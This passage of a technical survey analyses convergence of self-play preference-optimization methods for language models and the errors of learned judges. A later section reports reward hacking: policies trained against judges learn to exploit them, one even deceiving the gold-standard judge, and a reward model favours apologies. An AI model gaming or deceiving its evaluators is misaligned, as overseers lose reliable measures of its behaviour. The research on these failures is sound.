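For w′ = 0.5, the left side equals −0.2(w − 0.5)², which is never positive, so no one-weight policy can beat the policy with w = 0.5. That policy plays a, b and c with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. A policy that always plays a beats it 61% of the time, so its duality gap is 0.23. But the probability of a is at most 1/3 under any one-weight policy, so training an exploiter with the same architecture would reveal no weakness.

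Without a penalty, the outcome of gradient self-play also depends on the starting point. From any start below w = 1.5, it moves to w = 0.5. From any start above 1.5, where b has more than 47% of the probability, every step makes b more common, and the policy converges to always playing b, which loses to c 90% of the time. In a tabular policy, c's probability would rise relative to b's, and the policy would keep cycling. Here the last iterate converges from almost every start, but never to an equilibrium of the preference game.

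### A convergence theorem for parameterized policies

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove last-iterate convergence for general parameterized policies, under conditions that rule out such traps. Their basic algorithm is self-play policy gradient (SPG). Each update freezes the current policy as the opponent and takes one gradient step on J(θ; πₜ). To estimate the gradient, SPG samples two responses from the current policy and obtains a label p, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if y′ does. With Δ as before, the estimate is proportional to

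(1/2 − p + βΔ) · ∇[log π_θ(y) − log π_θ(y′)].

Moving against this gradient raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, while the βΔ term pulls their odds back toward the reference.

Online IPO, an existing method for fine-tuning language models, minimizes (Δ − (p − 1/2)/β)² on pairs newly sampled from the current policy. The gradient of that loss is 2/β times the expression above. SPG and Online IPO are therefore the same algorithm, except for the scaling and a limit that the proof places on extreme values of the first factor, and the theorem covers both algorithms.

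Progress is measured by the regularized suboptimality, SubOpt, which is half the regularized duality gap. The main condition is an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality:

‖∇J(θ; π_θ)‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2m · SubOpt(π_θ).

Apart from the error ε_PL, the inequality means that the gradient can vanish only at a policy that no opponent can exploit. The constant m sets how steep the objective must be at other policies. The inequality fails in the flat region at u = 6 unless m is tiny.

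Even a table does not satisfy this condition automatically. With a table, m is β times the square of the current policy's smallest probability, so it approaches zero as any response's probability does. To prevent this, the tabular version of SPG adds a correction after each step. The correction raises the probability of any response that has fallen below a set fraction of its probability under a fixed comparison policy, and subtracts the added probability from the response that has grown most relative to that policy. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the correction never increases the suboptimality if the fraction is small enough.

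For a network, they derive the PL inequality from two main conditions. The Fisher matrix must be non-degenerate, meaning that moving the weights a given small distance in any direction changes the policy by at least some minimum amount. The parameterization must also be compatible, meaning that some small change in the weights nearly reproduces the change in log-probabilities that the tabular update would make. The remaining error goes into ε_PL.

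Let G bound how much the response probabilities can change per unit change in the weights, and let L bound how quickly the gradient changes. With exact gradients, a step size γ of at most 1/(2L), and the stability condition βm ≥ G², the theorem gives

SubOpt(πₜ) ≤ (1 − γm/2)ᵗ SubOpt(π₀) + 3ε_PL/(2m).

The last term is an error floor that more training does not lower. It arises because suboptimality is measured against every possible opponent, including those the network cannot represent, such as the policy that always plays *a* in the one-weight example. Dividing by *m* can make even a small representation error large.

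With sampled labels, batch sizes must also grow during training. A network with many prompts then needs about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons to reach a suboptimality of ε, up to constants and logarithms. A table with a single prompt needs about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons.

### Where the stability condition comes from

Ordinary gradient descent works on a fixed objective, but in self-play the objective changes with every step because the opponent does. After an update from πₜ to πₜ₊₁, the new policy plays against πₜ₊₁ instead of πₜ, and the lowest loss that any policy could achieve against the opponent also changes.

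Tiapkin and colleagues show that the progress lost to this moving best response is at most half the product of two distances. The first is the distance from πₜ to πₜ₊₁, which is at most γG‖∇J‖. The second is the distance from πₜ₊₁ to its own best response, which is at most √(2 SubOpt/β) because the penalty keeps the best response close to any policy that is hard to exploit.

The condition follows from comparing this loss with the progress that the step makes. To first order in the step size, the step lowers the objective by γ‖∇J‖² and loses at most γG‖∇J‖√(SubOpt/(2β)). If ε_PL is zero, the PL inequality makes the gradient's length at least √(2m SubOpt), so

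loss / progress ≤ G / (2√(βm)).

The moving opponent undoes at most half of each step's progress when βm ≥ G², but the bound does not guarantee any progress when βm < G²/4.

The bound assumes the worst case at every step. Near the equilibrium, on-policy gradient steps converge for any positive β if they are small enough and the Fisher matrix is non-degenerate, even if the suboptimality sometimes rises. Tiapkin and colleagues note that earlier work on a similar algorithm in the convex, tabular setting needed no such condition. They leave open whether parameterized policies need it or whether it comes from their method of proof.

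### How large β would have to be

For a table, G is 1 and the proof gives m = βe^(−2/β)c². If the correction uses the reference policy for comparison, c = p²/(1 + p), where p is the smallest reference probability. The stability condition then becomes

βe^(−1/β) ≥ 1/c,

so when p is small, β must be at least about 1/p².

In the three-response game with reference (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), this requires β to be about 31. Using the uniform policy for comparison lowers the requirement to 13. No other choice does better, because the smallest of |Y| probabilities is at most 1/|Y|, so β must always exceed |Y|(|Y| + 1). At β = 13, the regularized equilibrium changes the odds between any two responses by at most 8%, so training would barely change the policy. At β = 0.1, a more typical setting, the proof's value of m is about 10⁻¹², and the condition fails by a factor of about 10¹³.

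Language models have far smaller reference probabilities. Llama-3, for example, chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so the least likely token at any position has a probability of at most 1/128,000. The least likely 100-token response then has a probability below 10⁻⁵¹⁰, and the tabular formula requires a β above 10¹⁰²⁰. Even if we count only fluent responses and assume that the reference gives each of their tokens a probability of at least one half, the smallest probability could still be around 10⁻³⁰, which requires a β of about 10⁶⁰. In the theorem for networks, the required β depends instead on the conditioning of the Fisher matrix, and there is no comparable formula for that conditioning in a transformer.

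Tiapkin and colleagues cite a test on rock-paper-scissors as evidence that small β causes trouble in practice, because the suboptimality did not fall steadily when β was small. A linear approximation suggests that the real threshold for β is far below the theorem's. The approximation is for tabular SPG on a deterministic version of the game, with a uniform reference policy and the largest step size the theorem allows. Near the equilibrium, the policy spirals outward only when β is below about 0.003, whereas the theorem's threshold is 13. As the step size shrinks, the real threshold approaches zero. A failure at small β may therefore mean only that the steps are too large.

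### Adding a proximal outer loop

To remove the lower limit on β, Tiapkin and colleagues place SPG inside a proximal point method. Each outer step solves the regularized game with a second penalty, of strength β/η, for moving away from the previous outer policy πₖ. Here η is the outer step size. The two penalties together act like one penalty of strength

λ = β + β/η

toward a geometric blend of π_ref and πₖ. A small enough η makes λ large enough for SPG's stability condition.

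The extra penalty does not move the target. If πₖ is already the regularized equilibrium π_β, the second penalty pulls toward π_β too, and the solution stays there. From anywhere else, an exact outer step satisfies

λ KL(π_β ‖ πₖ₊₁) ≤ (β/η) KL(π_β ‖ πₖ),

so the divergence shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + η for any positive β. As with COMAL, an exact step has no out-of-date error. But this method also keeps the pull toward π_ref, so it converges to π_β instead of the original equilibrium. When the inner games are solved only approximately, the proven factor is 1 + η/2 and a residual remains.

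The loop removes the limit on β but requires more training steps. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, raising λ to 13 requires η ≈ 0.008. At the proven rate, each tenfold cut in the divergence then takes about 600 outer steps. Within the first outer step, each tenfold cut in the suboptimality takes about 14,000 gradient steps under SPG's bound. Tiapkin and colleagues describe the number of outer steps as constant up to logarithms. This is correct with respect to the target accuracy, but the constant includes 2/η. With more possible responses, λ must be larger and η smaller, so the number of steps grows.

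Their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, replaces the nested loops with a second copy of the network, called the target. Training uses an IPO loss with penalties toward both the reference and the target. After each gradient step, the target's weights move a fraction κ of the way toward the trained network's:

θ_target ← (1 − κ)θ_target + κθ.

The simulations use a target penalty of 10β, which corresponds to η = 0.1 and λ = 11β, and κ falls as 1/(0.3t + 1). The values of κ add up to about 27 over 10,000 training steps, so the run is roughly comparable to 27 outer steps. Solving each of those steps exactly would cut the divergence about 13-fold.

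These settings do not come from the theorem. With β = 0.1, λ would be 1.1, well below the 13 the proof requires even for three responses. Nash Prox also averages weights, not policies.

### The conditions applied to a transformer

Transformers do not satisfy the Fisher condition as stated. In an attention layer, doubling the value matrix and halving the output projection matrix leaves every prediction unchanged. Moving the weights in some directions therefore has no effect on the policy, so the Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues. The low-rank adapters that Tiapkin and colleagues trained in their language-model experiments have the same redundancy, because each adapter is a product of two small matrices.

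This does not show that training fails to converge. A tabular softmax policy also has a redundant direction, since adding the same number to every parameter does not change its probabilities, yet it satisfies the PL inequality once the correction for rare responses is applied. The Fisher condition is one way to establish the inequality. A transformer might satisfy the inequality without meeting that condition, but no one has proved that one does.

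Compatibility is a more serious obstacle. For each prompt, the theorem defines the mismatch as the largest error on any response, including responses the model would almost never write. Tiapkin and colleagues acknowledge that this is stricter than the usual average over the policy's own responses, but argue that an expressive enough network can satisfy it. However, a model with 8 billion weights can change its log-probabilities in at most 8 billion independent directions, and there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible 100-token responses. Some mismatch is therefore likely, and the size of the resulting error floor is unknown.

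The correction for rare responses has no direct equivalent in a network either, because raising one response's logit changes weights that also affect other responses. The proximal version also requires that a small gradient in the weights imply a small gradient in the policy. Tiapkin and colleagues verify this for tables and for networks that meet the Fisher and compatibility conditions, which remain unproven for transformers.

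The average of log²(1/p) must also be finite, where p is the smallest reference probability of any response to a given prompt. This requirement is easier to meet, but for 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 128,000, the average is at least about 1.4 million, which makes the constants large.

### Simulations in which the gap is computable

In a game with few possible responses, researchers can compute the regularized duality gap exactly, even when the policy is a network. They don't need to train an exploiter, because the best response to π is the reference policy with the probability of each response y multiplied by exp(P(y beats π)/β) and then renormalized.

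Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO and competing algorithms with both tabular and neural network policies, using either exact gradients or gradients estimated from 100 samples per update. They drew the preference probabilities at random. The network had three layers with ReLU activations and a hidden width of 10.

| Policy | Gradients | Responses | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Exact | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
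| Table | Exact | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Table | Exact | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Table | Sampled | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Network | Exact | 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Network | Sampled | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The paper's written conclusions about convergence come from the exact tabular runs, which it plots down to a gap of 10⁻⁶. It plots the neural results without stating final gaps. Comparing the neural runs with the tabular ones cannot isolate the effect of the network, because the number of responses and the step size also differ. The game also has only one prompt, so the network receives random noise as input and never has to share weights across prompts.

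The neural runs also test EGPO's trial step only weakly. In a table, the trial step adds about ηω²/β times as much damping as the penalty provides, where ω is the strength of the game's rotation. With η = 0.003, β = 0.01 and the rotation of the three-response game, this is only about 1%, so EGPO behaves almost like regularized mirror descent at that step size.

In the exact tabular runs, Online IPO with pairs from the current policy did not converge at a steady exponential rate. This does not contradict the SPG theorem, which requires β to be above 110 when there are ten responses.

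*Unregularized Linear Convergence* reports that its experiments support OMWU with both tables and neural networks, but its theorem covers only tables. The theorem for SPG cannot extend OMWU's guarantee to networks, because OMWU uses no penalty (β = 0) and SPG's stability condition cannot hold without one.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested neural networks on a game with many contexts, which stand in for prompts. Each context is a random matrix that determines the preference probabilities between responses, so the policy must use the same weights to respond to many different games. The preferences generally do not fit a Bradley-Terry model. They compared Nash Prox with Online IPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO over 10,000 training steps and averaged the results over 25 random seeds.

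Nash Prox reached the lowest suboptimality. The plotted values run from about 0.01 to 0.07, equivalent to regularized duality gaps of 0.02 to 0.14. Online DPO diverged. Every baseline's suboptimality rose at some point during training, and the two-step update in EGPO did not stabilize EGPO.

This is weaker evidence than Tiapkin and colleagues claim when they call it a direct demonstration that last-iterate convergence needs the stability condition. A policy's suboptimality can rise and fall as the policy spirals toward equilibrium, and a step size that is too large can produce the same pattern. Varying β and the step size separately would help distinguish these explanations.

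The two papers' findings about EGPO are compatible. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO converges for a table, and their clearest simulations test that case. Tiapkin and colleagues tested it with weights shared across contexts, where the proof does not apply. The two-weight example suggests one way EGPO could fail to converge there: sharing weights can turn the gradient of its loss outward, and at small step sizes the trial step adds too little damping to compensate. A stronger penalty can compensate in that example, where a target penalty of 10β raises the total penalty from 0.01 to 0.11, well above the 0.0136 needed to turn the spiral inward.

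## Preference probabilities estimated from sampled responses

The examples so far used exact win rates, but a training run estimates them from a few sampled responses per prompt. These estimates are noisy, some are biased, and they contain no information about responses that the model never generates.

### Win rates over a small batch

SPPO estimates win rates directly. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, draw five responses to each prompt and compute

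P̂(yᵢ beats πₜ) = (1/5) Σₖ P(yᵢ beats yₖ).

The probabilities come from PairRM, a small model that compares two responses at a time. The SPPO loss then fits log[π(yᵢ)/πₜ(yᵢ)] to η(P̂ − 1/2).

The sum includes the comparison of yᵢ with itself, which always contributes 1/2. The other four responses are independent draws from πₜ, so on average the estimate is four fifths as far from 1/2 as the true probability is. If SPPO trained on all five responses, this bias would only reduce the step size from η to 0.8η. Wu and colleagues derive SPPO's other approximation, log Zₜ ≈ η/2, for preferences that are as random as coin flips. If the responses have a strict order instead, log Zₜ is close to η when η is large.

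Using PairRM's probabilities instead of yes/no labels reduces the noise. In the three-response game, response c wins 64% of the time against the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). For an opponent sampled from that policy, a single yes/no label has a variance of 0.23, while the preference probability has a variance of 0.08, all from the choice of opponent.

Wu and colleagues also estimated the win rates from only two of the five responses, the best and the worst. They tested both versions on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate was 28.3% with two responses and 28.5% with five, and they conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in these estimates. But both versions used all five responses to choose which to train on, and a benchmark score does not measure the distance to equilibrium.

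### One label per pair

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, proved that INPO's loss reproduces the regularized mirror descent step with only one yes/no label per pair. Write h(y, y′) for the new policy's log-probability gap between y and y′, minus the gap under the blend of the current and reference policies. Averaged over the random label, the loss for one pair is

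P(y beats y′)(h − η/2)² + P(y′ beats y)(h + η/2)² = [h − η(P(y beats y′) − 1/2)]² + constant.

Each pair therefore trains h toward its own preference margin, whereas the theory requires the difference between two win rates. Averaging over pairs removes this discrepancy. Because h is the difference of two numbers, one for each response, training has to fit each response's number to all of its comparisons at once. The response's opponents are drawn from πₜ, so the average of its comparisons is its win rate against πₜ. In the three-response game, no policy could match all the pair margins anyway, because the values of h around the cycle must sum to zero.

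The proof concerns the expected loss, which averages over many draws of the same response, but a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice. A table trained on one labelled pair would fit the noise in that label. Shared weights help here because they let a network average the errors over similar responses and prompts.

For each pair of responses y and y′, EGPO uses two labels, which compare y and y′ with a third response. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is correct on average if y and y′ are drawn uniformly from all responses. Online IPO uses one label per pair, and its gradient is also correct on average, apart from the clipping that its convergence proof adds.

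### Keeping only the best and the worst

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on selected pairs of responses rather than random ones. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses and ran a tournament of eleven comparisons to find the best and the worst. They discarded the pair if the response ranked best lost the final comparison between the two. Liu and colleagues likewise kept only the best and worst of five responses.

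This selection discards the strength of the preference. Suppose a policy plays a and b equally often, and a beats b 60% of the time. The exact step without a penalty raises the log-odds of a over b by 0.1η. Random pairs with random labels give the same result, because the 40% of labels that favour b cancel most of those that favour a. But a ranking always puts a first, so no labels cancel, and the loss's target is an increase of 0.5η. The target would be the same if a won only 51% of the time, when the exact step would be 0.01η.

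In a game with cycles, selecting pairs can also make the updates balance at a policy other than the equilibrium. Suppose the current policy in the three-response game is the exact equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Each sample contains five responses, ranked by their average win rate against the sample. Response a is best in 43% of samples and worst in 26%, and the figures are reversed for c. Minimizing INPO's loss on the best-worst pairs, without a penalty, raises the log-odds of a over c by about 0.16η, although the exact step would leave the policy unchanged. The selected updates balance at the uniform policy, which has a duality gap of 0.067. More samples of the same kind would not remove this error.

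SPPO also trains on only the best and worst of its five responses, but its loss uses their estimated win rates. In the same example, it raises the log-odds of a over c by only about 0.018η.

| Method | Responses drawn per prompt | What the loss uses | Average effect in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO as derived | 2 | One yes/no label | Exact regularized mirror descent step |
| Online IPO | 2 | One yes/no label | Exact policy gradient, apart from clipping |
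| EGPO as derived | 3 | Two labels against the same opponent | Exact update, if the pair is uniform |
| SPPO with all responses kept | 5 | Estimated win rates | Step of 0.8η, apart from the error in log Zₜ |
| SPPO in experiments | 5 | Estimated win rates of the best and worst | Biased, slightly in the example above |
| INPO in experiments | 8 | Best and worst | Biased; ignores the strength of the preference |
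| COMAL in experiments | 5 | Best and worst | Biased; ignores the strength of the preference |

### The noise floor in EGPO's theorem

Even an estimate that is right on average adds noise to every update. Zhou and colleagues include this noise in their theorem for EGPO. They assume that the errors in the estimated win rates average to zero, are independent across responses, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The bound then becomes

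E[KL(π_β ‖ π_T)] ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β ‖ π₀) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β.

The first term shrinks at the same linear rate as with exact win rates, but further training does not reduce the second.

Take β = 0.01 and 1,000 possible responses, and estimate each win rate from five yes/no comparisons. The average of n such comparisons satisfies the assumption with σ² = 1/(4n), which is 0.05 here. The floor is then

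4 × 0.05 × log(3,000)/0.01 ≈ 160 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. A uniform starting policy is at most log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats from any equilibrium, so the theorem does not exclude a policy that ends up much worse than it began. Lowering the floor to 0.1 takes about 8,000 comparisons per response. Since each EGPO update estimates all the win rates twice, that comes to 16 million comparisons per update.

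The actual divergence can be far lower than this floor of 160. If every update uses new samples, the errors partly cancel over time, and smaller steps average over more of them. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium, the divergence settles at about ησ²/(4β), which is about 0.0006 nats with five comparisons per response and the largest step the theorem permits, 1/2,001. The floor is high because of how the proof adds up errors, so it does not show that five comparisons are too few.

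Under the approximation, halving the step size halves the comparisons needed per update for a given noise level but doubles the updates needed to converge, so the total number of comparisons stays about the same. Zhou and colleagues' simulations are in line with the approximation. At β = 0.01, their tabular runs used a step size a hundred times smaller with sampled gradients than with exact ones.

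The independence assumption fails when a method compares several responses with the same few opponents, as SPPO does. If the sample happens to contain too many copies of an opponent b, the method overestimates every response that beats b.

### Why self-play policy gradient uses growing batches

Tiapkin and colleagues require growing batches because small steps alone do not control the noise in their proof. In ordinary gradient descent on a fixed objective, a small enough step does make the noise harmless. To first order in the step size, the noise is as likely to help as to hurt, and the harm comes from a second-order term that shrinks faster than the progress as the step size decreases.

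In self-play, the moving opponent adds a loss that the proof bounds by the distance the policy moves, and noise makes the policy move further whichever way it points. Suppose the noise in the gradient has length v/√B for a batch of B pairs. To first order, the proof guarantees progress of 2γm · SubOpt and allows a loss of up to

γG(v/√B)√(SubOpt/(2β)).

Both are proportional to the step size γ, so making it smaller does not help. Progress is certain only while

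SubOpt > G²v²/(8βm²B).

Reaching a lower suboptimality therefore requires a larger batch. Tiapkin and colleagues decrease the step size as 1/t and increase the batch size in proportion to t. A tabular policy with a single prompt needs 1/ε updates, so the batches add up to the 1/ε² comparisons given earlier.

With many prompts, the guarantee is weaker because some prompts can produce extreme gradients. Each gradient is multiplied by a factor that includes the log-ratio between the policy and the reference, which can be very large where the reference gives some responses tiny probabilities. The proof clips this factor at a threshold M. Clipping biases the gradient, and keeping the bias small enough requires M to grow as 1/√ε. The variance of the noise grows as M², which raises the number of comparisons from 1/ε² in the tabular case to 1/ε⁴. Making the target ten times stricter then takes 10,000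 times as many comparisons instead of 100 times as many.

The 1/ε² count can be restored with a stronger assumption, that the average of 1/p over prompts is finite, where p is the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response to a prompt. For 100-token answers from Llama-3's vocabulary, that average is at least 10⁵¹⁰, so the constants would be enormous.

It is unclear whether growing batches are necessary. Where small on-policy steps near the equilibrium move the policy toward it, standard results on stochastic approximation give local convergence with a fixed batch size if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Tiapkin and colleagues note that similar analyses of other methods avoid growing batches through variance reduction, which reuses earlier gradients to cancel some of the noise. They also argue that EGPO's theorem implicitly assumes growing batches, because the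 floor in the theorem falls only if σ² falls.

### Responses that never appear

Collecting more labels per response does not help with a response that the model never writes. The exact mirror descent step raises the log-probability of a strong response by the same amount whether the response is common or rare. With sampling, a tabular policy changes a response's odds only when that response appears in the data. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a million and each round draws five samples, it appears about once every 200,000 rounds. Until then, its win rate has no effect on training, even if it is 100%. In a neural network, updates to other responses may still change its probability, but they could raise or lower it. Wu and colleagues therefore list good coverage by the generated data among the assumptions behind their update.

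The KL penalty's coefficient, β, determines how rare a response can be under the reference policy and still affect the regularized equilibrium. A response's equilibrium probability is at most e^(1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a response with a reference probability of one in a billion stays negligible. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 10⁴³, and the equilibrium can depend on responses too rare to appear in any realistic number of samples.

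*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (June 2026) gives a negative result about INPO, using an example with one prompt and three responses. Response *a* always beats *b*, *b* always beats *c*, and *a* ties with *c*. The reference policy assigns probability e^(−1/(4β)) to each of *a* and *c*, and the remaining probability to *b*. INPO starts at the reference policy and draws n pairs per round. As long as every pair consists of two copies of *b*, the loss is the same for every policy, so training does not move the policy away from the reference.

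The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO makes no progress through round T if

4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4β)).

With β = 0.01 and 10,000 pairs per round, the policy has at least a 95% chance of staying unchanged for about 90,000 rounds. Yet an opponent that always plays *a* beats the policy almost every time. The opponent's KL penalty is 0.25, which leaves a regularized duality gap of about 0.5.

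This is a worst-case result, because the example makes the good response exponentially rarer as β falls. At β = 0.05, e^(1/(4β)) is only 148, so ordinary batches would soon contain response a. For a fixed reference policy, the waiting time depends on how often that policy produces the better response, which does not change as β falls. But the example shows that sampling new responses from the current policy in every round, as INPO does, is not enough to guarantee exploration.

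### Searching for informative opponents

The paper's remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy called the explorer. In each round, ENPO pairs responses from an earlier policy with responses from the explorer and adds the pairs to a dataset. It estimates the win rate of every stored response against the current policy and fits the next policy to these estimates. An extra loss term rewards the new policy for keeping its predecessor's responses likely, which limits how much the policy changes. ENPO then chooses a new explorer whose responses would best distinguish the new policy from alternatives that the data do not yet rule out.

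With this search, the cumulative regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, without the factor e^(1/β). Regret is the total advantage that the best fixed opponent would have had over the policies in the run. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains the relevant mirror descent steps, and it bounds the log-ratios between candidates. Its guarantee covers the mixture of all the policies or the one with the smallest duality gap, but not the last policy. Identifying the policy with the smallest gap would require knowing the duality gaps.

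ENPO also needs many labeled comparisons. In round t, it compares each of t(t + 1) stored responses with t opponents, so round 100 alone takes about a million comparisons. The average regret after T rounds falls as 1/√T, so reaching an average of ε takes 1/ε² rounds and a total of 1/ε⁸ comparisons, up to constants and logarithms. ENPO is not designed to minimize this number. A variant called BENPO lowers the total regret to about log T, but it must solve the estimated game exactly in every round.

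The practical version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that needs less computation, and takes a few gradient steps per round. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each and repeated every configuration three times. The table shows the average length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o mini. The original model scored 34.8%.

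| Step size η | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 267 | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| 533 | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 1,067 | 30.2% | 58.3% |

At the largest step size, INPO fell below the original model on all four benchmark measures in every run, while DENPO stayed above it. At the smallest step size, INPO's averages were slightly higher than DENPO's on all four. DENPO's advantage appeared only with larger steps, which suggests that it came at least as much from stability as from discovering rare responses.

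The methods also estimated preferences differently. INPO drew eight responses per prompt and kept the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest reward margins. DENPO drew two responses per prompt, compared them with four more from the current policy, and trained on every prompt. INPO's loss sets the same target gap of η/2 however weak the preference is, so large steps may have magnified the bias from selecting pairs. DENPO's better scores could come from exploration, the term that limits how far the policy moves, or its less selective data.

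## Learned judges and whether their preferences cycle

When a learned judge supplies the labels, a convergence proof applies to the game defined by the judge's preferences, which can differ from people's. More samples and labels bring a training run closer to the judge's preferences. What the proof implies for people therefore depends on the judge's errors. Whether training needs a special algorithm depends on whether the judge's preferences cycle.

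### From the judge's game to people's

Write P̂(y beats y′) for the judge's preference probability and P(y beats y′) for people's, and suppose the two differ by at most ε on every pair. The win rate of one policy against another is an average of preference probabilities, so it also changes by at most ε when people replace the judge. Therefore

DualGap(π) = 2 · max_π′ P(π′ beats π) − 1 ≤ 2 · [max_π′ P̂(π′ beats π) + ε] − 1.

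The right-hand side is the duality gap in the judge's game plus 2ε. The same bound holds for the regularized gap, because the KL penalties do not depend on the judge.

The bound is fairly tight. Suppose people prefer a to b 55% of the time, but the judge estimates 49%. The equilibrium under the judge's preferences is to always play b, which has a judged gap of zero. Its true gap is 0.10, close to the bound of 0.12.

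A duality gap never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.5. A judge that always returns the same yes/no verdict on a given pair has an error of 0.5 when people are evenly split on that pair. If people split 60 to 40 and the judge sides with the majority, its error is still 0.4.

Testing a policy with the judge that trained it cannot reveal the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues evaluated COMAL with the same two reward models that had labelled its training data, to compare algorithms under controlled conditions. The resulting win rates measure how often those reward models prefer COMAL's outputs.

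### Length and presentation order

Judges make some errors before any policy trains against them. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarize 200 newspaper articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Some of this difference may not be bias, because longer summaries may also be better and the study collected no human verdicts.

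The order of the summaries also affected the judges' choices. Each judge saw every pair of length-controlled summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. When the prompt put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%.

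Order bias can erase a preference from the game. If a judge picks the same position whichever response is shown first, and the training run averages its verdicts over both orders, the pair gets a preference probability of exactly 1/2. Randomizing the order has the same effect on average. The error on that pair is then the distance between people's preference probability and 1/2.

A judge's bias toward longer responses instead favours the same responses in every comparison. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can fully capture such a bias. The judge's preferences stay transitive, and the equilibrium moves toward longer responses.

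Zarei and colleagues reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65% by letting judges declare ties and having them analyse the summaries before comparing them. But the judges declared ties in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. With so many ties, a policy can be an equilibrium simply because the judge cannot tell its responses from better ones.

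### How training finds the judge's errors

A less pessimistic bound replaces the largest error with an average over the policy's own responses:

DualGap(π) ≤ judged gap + 2 · max_y′ Σ_y π(y) [P(y′ beats y) − P̂(y′ beats y)].

The sum measures how much the judge overrates the policy against an opponent y′. It may be small for the initial policy, but training raises the probability of whatever the judge overrates.

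For example, suppose the three-response game has a fourth response, d. People prefer each of the other responses to d 90% of the time, but the judge gives d a 60% chance of beating each of them. Suppose also that the reference policy plays d once in 10,000 times and otherwise follows the equilibrium mixture of a, b and c. Only about one in 5,000 pairs drawn from this policy contains d, so a test on such pairs would find almost no errors.

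In the judge's game, however, d beats everything. Each mirror descent step with η = 0.3 multiplies the odds of d by e^0.03, and after about 300 steps d makes up half of the policy's responses. The policy converges to always playing d, where the judged gap is zero and the true gap is 0.8.

A strong enough KL penalty prevents this. At β = 0.1, the judge's regularized equilibrium puts about 0.03% probability on d. At β = 0.01, it puts 69% on d, and the true gap is 0.55.

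Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observed this kind of over-optimization in language models. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a gold standard in place of people, trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts, and then trained policies against those judges by reinforcement learning. When the judge did not reason before scoring, most policies eventually received its top score while their gold-standard score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

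One of their experiments closely resembles self-play preference optimization. A pairwise judge compared several responses from the same policy, and each response's reward was its average win rate against the others, which estimates the win rate that the mirror descent step uses. The policy learned to exploit the judge, even though the judge agreed with the gold standard on 90% of held-out pairs.

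Agreement on held-out data was also a poor guide to which judge would train the better policy. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But only the smaller judge produced a policy that scored highly with the gold-standard judge. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read that policy's outputs, they found it had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge as well. Checking a policy with a second judge therefore misses the errors that both judges share.

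The overrated feature can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but by less each time. Another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that ensembles of reward models reduce the problem but don't remove it. COMAL's judge is one such ensemble, an average of two reward models.

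### Robust Nash alignment

A policy can also hedge against the judge's errors. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, let an adversary choose both the opponent and the preferences. The adversary may choose any preference probabilities p that satisfy

Σ [p log(p/p̂) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂))] ≤ ρ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses and p̂ is the judge's probability for each. The policy maximizes its regularized win rate in the worst case. If people's preferences lie in this set, that worst-case value is a lower bound on what the policy achieves with people.

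All pairs share the budget ρ. Each term is at least 2(p − p̂)², so an adversary who uses all of it on one pair can move that preference by at most √(ρ/2), or 0.32 when ρ = 0.2. Covering small errors on every pair takes a much larger budget. For example, 1,000 responses form 499,500 pairs, and if the judge is off by 0.05 on each, ρ must be at least about 2,500.

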